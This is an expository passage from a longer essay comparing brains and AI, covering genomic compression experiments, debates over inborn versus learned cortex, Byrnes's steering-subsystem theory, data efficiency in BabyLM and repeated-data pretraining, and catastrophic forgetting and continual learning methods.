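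This estimate understates the shortfall, because it assumes that all of a person's DNA describes the brain and ignores the strengths of the synapses. *Lost in translation* counts only one bit per synapse and still arrives at 10¹⁴ bits, about 17,000 times what the human genome can hold. Small animals do not face the same limit. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, cite the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome of about 200 million bits. A complete table of which neuron connects to which needs 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000, so the worm's genome could hold about 2,000 copies of it.

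The calculation rules out a stored wiring list for the human brain, but it does not limit how complex an inborn circuit can be. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game, which is short but takes an enormous amount of learning to carry out. A small genome could therefore produce either a brain full of ready-made skills or one that has to learn nearly everything.

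Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is useful because it forces evolution to keep only wiring rules that work broadly. He points out that our genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size. This is weak support, because much of a very large genome is repeated sequence that adds little information. The idea is easier to test in artificial networks.

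### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, who work in Zador's institute and include him, used a small network to stand for the genome and a large one to stand for the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their partners. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats three steps:

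1. The large network trains briefly on its task.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. The small network generates a complete new set of weights, and the large network starts again from those.

The team ran 500 rounds of this on handwritten digits. Small networks with 1,973 adjustable numbers in total could then generate a classifier with 636,010, a compression of 322 times. That classifier was 94% accurate before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With only 613 numbers in the "genome", accuracy was still 79%. When the team shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on the pattern of connections.

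Compact rules can therefore encode a working ability, at least an easy one. The human brain would need far more compression. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could provide it, because the smallest possible "genome" grows with the length of the neurons' labels, not with the number of connections. Ten binary digits can label about 1,000 neurons, and 37 can label 100 billion. This allows for a compact rule but doesn't show that one could encode a skill as complex as building a spider's web. The method also uses what the large network learns to update the "genome", whereas an animal's learning does not rewrite its DNA.

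The inborn start did not speed up later learning. On colour pictures, networks that began with 76% accuracy improved along the same curve as networks with random weights, but started further along it. A "genome" evolved on digits slightly slowed learning on clothing pictures.

Compression did help with some new tasks. The team took a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles and reused its first layer in a new network that learned to recognize house numbers. The new network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data if the layer had gone through the bottleneck, and after 4.8 if the team had copied it directly. In another test, a simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced tricks such as tumbling or gliding on its back, but networks that had passed through the bottleneck learned only normal running. They also adapted faster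 when the team raised gravity by half. These results give Zador's suggestion some support, although the compression in the cheetah test was less than fivefold.

### Three views of the newborn cortex

Steven Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum. He means that these structures begin with outputs that are useless to the animal, like an artificial network with random weights or an empty memory. Their learning rules, large-scale layout and settings such as learning rates would still be inborn. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly also thinks the cortex learns from scratch. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a small set of simple circuits, and that people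 learn every significant mental procedure.

People who think the cortex starts out random mainly cite evidence that it is similar everywhere and adapts to whatever input it gets. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the visual pathway of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process the clicks in what would normally be visual cortex. Experience clearly has a large effect on what an area of cortex does. But an area could have useful wiring at birth and still change this much, so the ferret experiment doesn't show whether the cortex starts out random.

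Others think genes supply much more specific machinery. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides argue that natural selection produced separate mental mechanisms for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum models learning as a choice among structured hypotheses about the world. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that such a model needs a complete set of hypotheses and their starting probabilities before it can learn.

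The evidence for this view comes mostly from what young animals can do. Ullman (2019) reports in *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence* that within months of birth, and with almost no explicit teaching, infants recognise hands, follow other people's gaze and distinguish characters who help from those who hinder. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Zador describes monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. He also cites work on deer mice, whose burrows differ in length and complexity between species. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

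These behaviours are inborn, but they aren't enough to identify which part of the brain is responsible. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, detects motion, threats and simple face-like patterns. If it turns a newborn's head towards faces, the cortex will soon have plenty of faces to learn from, even if it starts with no inborn information about them. O'Reilly counts this mechanism as evidence for his side. Defenders of inborn modules also point out that each specialised area of cortex appears in nearly the same place in everyone, but this could be because each area receives the same kind of input in everyone. Recordings from the cortex before the relevant experience would be better evidence than behaviour.

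Zador thinks evolution resembles pretraining. He describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, natural selection improves the starting state over generations, and in the inner loop, learning adapts it within one lifetime. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so comparing it with a child's learning alone is misleading. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for that training as "supervised learning".

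Evolution is analogous to pretraining in that both prepare a system for tasks it has not yet encountered. But natural selection does not compute a gradient, and it changes wiring rules instead of individual synapses. The two processes also pass on very different amounts of information. A developer who adapts an LLM to a new job starts with all its weights. At two bytes each, the 379 billion weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, about a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. The genome could encode a pretrained cortex only in a drastically compressed form, as in the bottleneck experiments.

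Byrnes rejects the idea that genes pretrain the cortex. He expects two pathways side by side, one inborn and one that learns, whereas pretraining would produce a single pathway that works to some extent at birth and then improves. Smell in fruit flies fits his view, since odour signals go both to the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and to the lateral horn, which handles inborn responses.

Some findings are consistent with all three views. Young rats form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, and they form new maps wherever they go next. In Zador's view, the map's scaffolding is inborn and its contents are learned. Someone who thinks the hippocampus learns from scratch can agree and count the scaffolding as part of the learning machinery. The three views differ only on how much information the scaffolding contains about the particular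 world the animal will live in.

AI has changed this debate less than one might expect. LLMs start with random weights yet learn language, which defeats the old argument that knowledge must be inborn because no general learning mechanism could be powerful enough. But as Rothschild says, one learning mechanism can work across many subjects and still be helped by inborn biases about number, space or living things. The success of LLMs shows that these biases are unnecessary given enough text, but leaves open whether children have them.

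Ullman proposes a middle position in which genes supply "proto concepts", simple detectors that provide teaching signals for more complex ideas. In a model he published with colleagues in 2012, an inborn detector responds when one thing makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector gives the system labelled examples of hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so hands and an inborn face detector together provide examples of where a person is looking. Gaze then helps a child work out what people want. In this account, children learn the concepts of hand and gaze without being born with them or told about them.

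### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes extends this idea to the whole brain. He developed his theory, which Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes, because he expects future AI to have a similar design and wants to know how to make it safe. In his theory, everything that learns from scratch belongs to the learning subsystem, which builds a world model, proposes plans and predicts how well they will turn out. The steering subsystem is the other 10% or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It has some plasticity, but its circuits are mostly inborn. They run reflexes that must work from birth and send reward and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem.

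The theory explains how similar brains can learn different things. Squirrels and people have much the same kind of cortex, but a squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining the approval of others. Rewards for surviving or having offspring would come too late to teach an animal anything, so evolution has built in rewards for intermediate steps such as eating, keeping warm, playing and exploring.

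A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will probably feel ashamed. If shame depends on a signal from the steering subsystem, it is hard to explain what triggers that signal. No inborn circuit can contain the concept of an admired colleague, because she learned that concept, and her genes could not have specified which neurons would come to represent it.

Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal in the steering subsystem from whatever is currently active in the learning subsystem. Laughter shows how this could work:

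1. An inborn circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo is enough.
2. At the same moment, the baby's cortex represents the situation in patterns it has learned, such as a familiar face or voice.
3. A thought assessor receives input from many of those patterns and predicts whether laughter is about to happen.
4. The real signal arrives and corrects the prediction. Inputs that helped become stronger, and misleading ones become weaker.
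5. Eventually the assessor can predict laughter from learned patterns alone, such as the build-up to a joke. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and can respond with laughter, although it has no representation of jokes.

A simple error-correcting rule would be enough for step 4. Suppose a child's uncle growls playfully in the kitchen, and the child laughs. The assessor has one input for the growl and one for the kitchen, both with a weight of 0, so its prediction is 0 and the error is 1. If each active input changes by half the error, both weights rise to 0.5. The next day the child is in the kitchen alone and does not laugh. The prediction is 0.5, the error is −0.5, and the kitchen's weight falls to 0.25. After one more day of each kind, the weights are about 0.63 for the growl and 0.19 for the kitchen. If the two kinds of day keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and 0.

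One assessor would predict how good or bad a thought is overall, so it would solve a problem similar to the one the value estimate V solves in temporal-difference learning. The others would predict things such as goosebumps, tears or running from a predator. Byrnes suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in the striatum and related structures.

### What is known about steering

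The best-established part of the theory is that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits for particular behaviours, including social ones. Marblestone cites work at Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, where researchers identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that help control mating. Researchers who tickled rats have identified circuits for something like laughter.

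Thought assessors are still a conjecture. Marblestone, who finds the theory persuasive, calls it "far from validated in its details" and says neither its biology nor its algorithms are fully worked out. He thinks testing it properly would take several years and very large brain-mapping projects. The sharp division between learning and steering is also uncertain, because it depends on the disputed claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

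Marblestone offers three pieces of evidence that fit the theory without proving it. In a 2023 paper in Nature, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Inborn circuits for many specific purposes would need more kinds of cell than a structure that learns from scratch, which could repeat a few kinds many times. But these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone.

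Evidence from songbirds bears more directly on reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note it sings is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and the song stays as it is. The bird gets no food for a good note, so its brain must calculate the reward by comparing what it hears with something it has learned. A reward can therefore depend on learned content, as Byrnes's theory requires. The circuit that makes this comparison could be a thought assessor or something more specialised that evolved only for song.

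Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. This arrangement looks like many teaching signals training separate predictors, and researchers can examine it closely because they have a full map of the fly's wiring. Mammals may not work the same way, since their brains are much larger and their dopamine neurons seem less neatly divided.

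### How nutrients teach flavour preferences

A recent study found a teaching signal of this specialised kind in a mammal, the mouse. Animals come to prefer the flavours of nutritious foods, even though the gut detects the nutrients well after the tongue tastes the food. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reported in November that researchers led by Zachary Knight at the University of California, San Francisco, had found a dopamine pathway that links a food's flavour to the nutrients detected later.

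*A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a 2025 preprint by Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which mice could lick two flavoured drinks. Licking one sent sugar straight into the stomach, and licking the other sent water. After six days, normal mice's preference for the flavour paired with sugar had risen from 35% to 81%. When the team silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during training, the preference rose only from 48% to 53%. Those mice could still learn to avoid a flavour that came before sickness, and they ate familiar foods normally.

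The sugar caused a large dopamine release in the front of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what events signify, but little or none in the parts of the striatum that the team recorded. The release was mainly on the left side of the brain, and human volunteers showed the same asymmetry. With another liquid food, the release began about 48 seconds after the nutrients reached the stomach. It depended on particular sensors in the gut. Glucose, which activates the relevant sugar sensor, caused a release, but fructose, which does not, caused none.

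Grove and colleagues then replaced the nutrients with artificial stimulation of the dopamine fibres, 20 seconds after the mice drank a flavour with no calories. Stimulation in the front of the basolateral amygdala made the mice prefer that flavour, but stimulation in four other places, including two parts of the striatum important for other kinds of learning from dopamine, did not. The effective stimulation apparently did nothing except teach the mice about flavours, since it didn't make them eat more and they would not work to receive it.

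A general reward signal would not behave like this. The genes seem to specify which sensors matter, which dopamine neurons respond and where their signals go, while experience determines which flavour the mouse comes to prefer. Byrnes and Marblestone expect a steering signal to work much like this. The study did not test whether the learned prediction then influences the inborn circuits that trained it, which it would have to do to be a thought assessor.

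### Are training signals what AI is missing?

Marblestone thinks AI builders have most left to learn from neuroscience about training signals. Patel sums up his guest's view as saying that the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, not its architecture. Song learning and flavour learning support the idea that brains use many specialised signals, but there is much less evidence that AI would benefit from copying them.

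Simple training signals have taken AI a long way. Rothschild notes that predicting the next piece of text was enough to produce systems that translate, summarise and hold a conversation. Image generators learn by predicting the random noise that a program has added to a picture. Chess programs reached superhuman strength by learning from wins and losses. In 2019, Zador judged that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and doubted that enlarging them would make them even as intelligent as a mouse. LLMs have since far surpassed a four-year-old at both, without any library of inborn signals. Marblestone acknowledges that simple methods with a lot of computing power have tended to beat hand-crafted detail, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson".

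Yet the same history shows how much a training signal can matter. Temporal-difference learning made chess manageable by giving the network a target at every move instead of only a result at the end. Rothschild argues that breakthroughs in language, images and games all depended on finding a target that a network could learn from. Signals that resemble inborn drives have helped too. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, AI agents made little progress until researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. But that reward is a single, general curiosity signal, whereas Byrnes proposes hundreds of specific ones.

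Inborn signals may also be more useful to an animal than to an LLM. Rothschild describes a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that evolution has specialised the human mind mainly in perception, attention, motivation and movement, and left the central learning mechanisms general. On that view, inborn signals affect learning largely by determining what a child looks at, listens to and tries. An LLM doesn't choose its pretraining data. People decided what was worth writing down, and developers selected the most useful parts. Machines that must find their own experience, such as robots, would be a fairer test of Marblestone's claim.

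## Why do people learn from less data, and keep learning?

By adolescence, a child has heard something like 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, on about 40 trillion tokens, one of the largest figures any developer has disclosed. The size of this gap depends heavily on what counts as data and which skill is being compared. People also keep learning all their lives, while an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. The cause of this second difference is well understood. A network trained on something new tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Brains seem to avoid this partly by replaying old experiences.

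### Counting the data

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 40 trillion tokens are roughly 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times what the child hears. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 130,000. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to train AI on much less text, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Both ratios fall within that range.

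But these ratios compare how much data each learner received, whereas efficiency depends on how much a learner needs to reach a given skill. Much of an LLM's training text covers things few 13-year-olds know, such as case law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. A model that knew only what a teenager knows would presumably need less text, though nobody has established how much less.

Words are also a tiny part of what a child takes in. Koch, McLean and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and extrapolated to roughly 10 million bits per second for a human eye (*How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, 2006). Two eyes would send 2.5 megabytes per second, or about 550 terabytes by the age of 13 if the child is awake for 13 hours a day. Touch might add a tenth, since touch fibres in the skin are roughly a tenth as numerous as fibres in the optic nerves. Llama 4 Scout's training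 data comes to about 160 terabytes at four bytes per token, so on this count the child received nearly four times as much data as the model.

Evolution can pass on at most 0.75 gigabytes of information through the human genome, somewhat more than the 0.53 gigabytes in 100 million words.

| What counts as the child's data | Child's total | Ratio of the LLM's data to the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 0.53 gigabytes | 300,000 to 1 |
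| Words and genome | 1.28 gigabytes | 125,000 to 1 |
| Words, genome, sight and touch | About 600 terabytes | About 1 to 4 |

The last row exaggerates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is much like the next and the two eyes see nearly the same thing. Sight also can't explain how children learn language from so few words, since children who are blind from birth learn to talk well. The middle row may understate evolution's share, because it counts the information that evolution passed on but not the experience that produced it, the lives and deaths of animals over hundreds of millions of years. An LLM has a hidden inheritance too, because people designed its learning procedure and did much of the observing and thinking behind its training text.

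The ratio of 300,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the difference in the amount of text, but a bad measure of how much better the brain's learning algorithm is. It is more informative to train a machine on as many words as a child gets and then test specific skills.

### Language models with a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words of training text. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

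*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the leading entries with results from related research. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words from the text on either side. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time. Most of the learning happened within the first 10 million words, and constructions that were hard for a model at that point usually stayed hard with more text.

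These averages hide poor results on some constructions that, linguists have long argued, children master despite rarely hearing them. One example is forming a question from a sentence that contains another clause. On a test of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it hardly beat chance at forming questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, when they have heard around 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that LLMs have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument that children need inborn knowledge of grammar.

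Small models are much further behind on knowledge of the world. EWoK, another BabyLM test, asks a model to choose between a plausible and an implausible version of a situation, so guessing again scores about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score on the 100-million-word leaderboard at the time was 59.5%. A single figure for data efficiency makes little sense, because a small model learns most basic grammar from as many words as a child hears, but little about how things behave, which children can learn by watching and touching them.

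In the third round of the challenge, the organisers limited entrants in the larger track to ten passes through their text. None of those entries beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, although some entries in the 10-million-word track did better than the same method. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the training objective or the architecture worked best. The most popular idea, presenting simple text before difficult text, roughly as parents do, was less effective. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese. By May 2026, the best English BLiMP score in that multilingual track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

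These models probably don't learn as children do. Models trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, whereas a model that learned like a child should do better with speech addressed to children. The models also process their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. In earlier rounds, the organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues regard this as an unsupported assumption about how children acquire grammar.

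### More learning from the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to make models learn from less text. New text was plentiful and computing power was scarce, so training on new text was a better use of a chip than repeating old text. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% and the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

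Repeating the training text helps for a while. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrinks quickly. With many more passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens using two old remedies. One was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights that repeatedly help fit the data stay large. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 in one passage and 0.1 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.20, where loss is minus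 the natural logarithm of the probability. Averaging their predictions gives 0.5 both times, which lowers the loss to 0.69. The team estimated that, with unlimited computing power, the two remedies together would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. They also trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this further with a model of 1.8 billion weights and only 100 million tokens, close to a child's share. Their procedure has three parts:

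1. The learning rate rises and falls every two passes through the text, and the program saves a copy of the model each time it reaches the bottom. The high rate pushes the model away from its last solution, so the copies differ from one another.
2. After a warm-up, each new copy learns from the text and also from the probabilities that the previous copy assigned to every possible next word.
3. A short calculation on text that no copy has seen decides how much each copy should count in the final average.

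After 960 passes in total, the combined model predicted new text as well as a standard recipe would with about 12.9 times as much data. On three tests of simple science and everyday physical knowledge, it did as well as the standard recipe would with 16 times as much data, but its average score was only 66%.

These methods use ordinary gradient descent and copy nothing from the brain, so part of the difference between people and machines comes from how developers have chosen to use their computing power. Most of the difference would remain even if a gain of 12.9 times held at full scale, since the ratio of 300,000 would fall only to about 23,000. The gain may not hold, because *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested only up to 1.5 billion weights and 3 billion tokens. It also warns that reaching the best possible result can take too many sequential training steps to be practical.

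### Learning to drive

Driving seems to be another example of people learning from less data. A writer who covered alternatives to LLMs for the publication Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence in Florida, and has driven for over 14 years without an accident. The AI system in Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage alone is about 130,000 times as much.

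The comparison has the same faults as the one for language. Waymo's total includes years of carrying passengers after the system could drive, so it does not measure how much driving the system needed to learn. The two drivers also reach different standards. Newly licensed teenagers crash far more often than experienced drivers, while in a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had many fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Finally, the teenager starts with 16 years of practice at judging distances, predicting what people will do and riding in cars, and spends those 50 hours learning to apply this knowledge with a steering wheel and pedals.

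A fairer comparison with a human learner would use a machine that could already interpret scenes and movement before it was trained to drive. If it still needed millions of miles of practice, that would be clearer evidence of a flaw in its learning algorithm.

### Catastrophic forgetting

An LLM can't just keep training on whatever comes along, because learning new things damages old knowledge. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network sums that added one, then sums that added two. It quickly lost the first set as it learned the second.

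A network with two weights shows why. It predicts whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. One input is on if the animal is a bird, and the other is on if it is small. The prediction is the sum of the weights whose inputs are on. Both weights start at 0.

The first task is the sparrow, a small bird that flies. Both inputs are on, so training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5 and the prediction is 1. The second task is the penguin, a large bird that doesn't fly. Only the "bird" input is on, so training lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the "small" weight at 0.5. The network is now right about penguins, but its prediction for sparrows has fallen to 0.5. The two tasks don't conflict, since weights of 0 for "bird" and 1 for "small" would get both animals right. But training on penguins can't raise the "small" weight, because that input is off.

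Alternating the two tasks solves the problem. When training returns to the sparrow, the error is 0.5, so each weight rises by 0.25. The penguin then brings the bird weight back to 0 and leaves the other at 0.75. After another round, the other weight is 0.875, and the weights continue to approach values that give the right answer for both animals. LLM pretraining avoids most forgetting in this way, because developers shuffle their data and average the corrections from many different passages. A deployed model has no such mixture. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed explains that a naive update on one example from a single stream of experience harms everything the model knew before.

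### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

A child can learn about penguins on a single visit to the zoo without forgetting about sparrows. The leading explanation comes from *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, published in 1995 by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. They proposed that the brain has two memory systems because a single system could not learn quickly without overwriting what it had already learned. The hippocampus stores each episode immediately, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so that one memory hardly disturbs another. The cortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that let it generalise. The hippocampus later replays its episodes, especially during sleep, and the cortex learns a little from each replay. These replays are mixed with older material, so the zoo visit becomes one example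 among many, as in the alternating schedule above.

Two findings support this theory. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept his language, his general knowledge and many memories from long before the operation. The theory predicts this pattern, because the cortex would already have learned the older material. The plateau potentials described earlier can create a place cell after one or two laps of a treadmill, so hippocampal synapses can change as fast as the theory requires.

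Replay is visible in recordings of brain activity. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep*, found that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards. Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, tested whether replay helps rats learn. While rats slept after practising in a maze, the researchers used stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other moments.

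The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, though. In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Tse, Langston and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where in an arena to find each flavour of food. The rats could then learn new flavour-place pairs in a single trial, and they still remembered them after the team destroyed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland later showed in simulations that a network can also learn new facts quickly, with little damage to old ones, if the new facts fit what it has already learned. In the bird example, adding a robin would cause no damage, because the network already predicts that small birds fly.

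It is also unclear how the brain mixes in old knowledge. The theory requires old memories to be replayed along with new ones, but recordings mostly show the replay of recent experience. The cortex may reactivate its own older memories during sleep, though there is much less evidence about that.

### Replay buffers, protected weights and fresh units

Engineers can copy the alternating schedule directly with a replay buffer, which stores past examples so that training can mix them with new ones. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) used one in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, where a network learned to play Atari video games. The network trained on examples drawn at random from its last million frames, which kept the latest stretch of play from dominating training. Replay buffers solve the same problem as hippocampal replay with a similar algorithm. Their drawback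 is that the system must keep the old data, so an assistant that learned from millions of users would have to store their conversations.

Another method protects important weights without needing old data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, then adds a penalty for moving it. In the bird network, both weights matter equally to the prediction for the sparrow. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance that each weight moves from 0.5. Training on the penguin then minimises b² + (b − 0.5)² + (s − 0.5)², where b is the bird weight and s is the weight for "small". The minimum is at b = 0.25 and s = 0.5, so the network predicts 0.25 for the penguin and 0.75 for the sparrow. It forgets less than before but gets neither animal right, even though b = 0 and s = 1 would get both right.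 The penalty treats each weight separately, so it discourages raising s even when that would make up for lowering b.

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, and tested it only on the new pair each time. With one setting, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Over time, some units stopped responding to any input, many of the rest became redundant, and the weights grew large.

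Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to the ordinary training procedure. It keeps a running score of how useful each unit is and periodically replaces a few of the least useful with new ones that have random incoming weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well. Richard Sutton, who took part in the research, explains in the interview with Javed that ordinary training introduces random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up.

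Continual backpropagation restores a network's capacity to learn, but it does not preserve old knowledge by itself. Sutton wants to combine it with a separate step size for every weight, which the network would learn as it goes, so that most weights would hardly change when a new example arrived. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with this combination, but it is still a plan. He and Javed have founded a company to build such a system and hope to do so within a couple of years. Javed adds that the method would not work on an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start.

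### Does reading notes count as learning?

LLMs do learn things while in use. A model can play an invented card game right after reading a description of it, and an assistant can write notes to a file and read them in its next conversation. People in AI disagree about whether this amounts to continual learning. The question matters in practice because, if it does, developers may not need to change the weights at all.

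Sequoia Capital's Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, argued that general skills could be stored in the weights, which all users share, while whatever concerns a particular user could go in the context, the text in front of the model. Notes in the context can't overwrite the model's other knowledge, people can read and correct them, and deleting a mistaken one undoes the damage. Learning in context can also involve more than looking things up, as it did when the gated network adapted to new gambling odds.

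Sutton replies that forming new concepts requires the same kind of weight learning that created the model. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to do it by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine written notes replacing that practice. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point in a 2025 essay by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written advice to the next.

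Context is also limited in size. The largest K2-Horizon model can take in 512,000 tokens, while a child's 100 million words would come to about 133 million tokens, 260 times as much. A system of notes must therefore select and summarise, and it can lose a detail that turns out to matter. Learning in context also depends on heavy pretraining, whereas people can learn quickly after far less text. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not learn in context reliably, and cite work suggesting that the underlying mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

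Molaison couldn't remember new events, but he improved from day to day at tracing a shape that he could see only in a mirror, while insisting that he had never tried it before. An LLM with a notebook has the opposite problem, because it can record events but gains from practice only the skills it can put into words. Continual learning means learning during use without destroying what was learned before. Notes make this possible for facts, preferences and instructions, but not for skills that people acquire by doing. For many office tasks, though, good notes may be enough.

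### Changing the weights in use

Some products already update their models' weights from use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company trains Tab by reinforcement learning on whether users accept its suggestions, and releases new versions several times a day. In September 2025 Cursor announced that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them 28% more often. Javed counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because each update pools data from a great many people, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

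Updating a model from a single document is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a team at MIT trained a model to write out the implications of a passage and then train on what it had written. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as the model worked through more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

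*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, reduced that kind of damage later the same year. Their model contains a large table of memory entries and uses only a few of them for any text. When new facts arrive, training changes only the entries that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. Performance on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% after training all the weights on the same facts. McClelland and colleagues attributed a similar principle to the hippocampus, that memories with little overlap hardly disturb one another.

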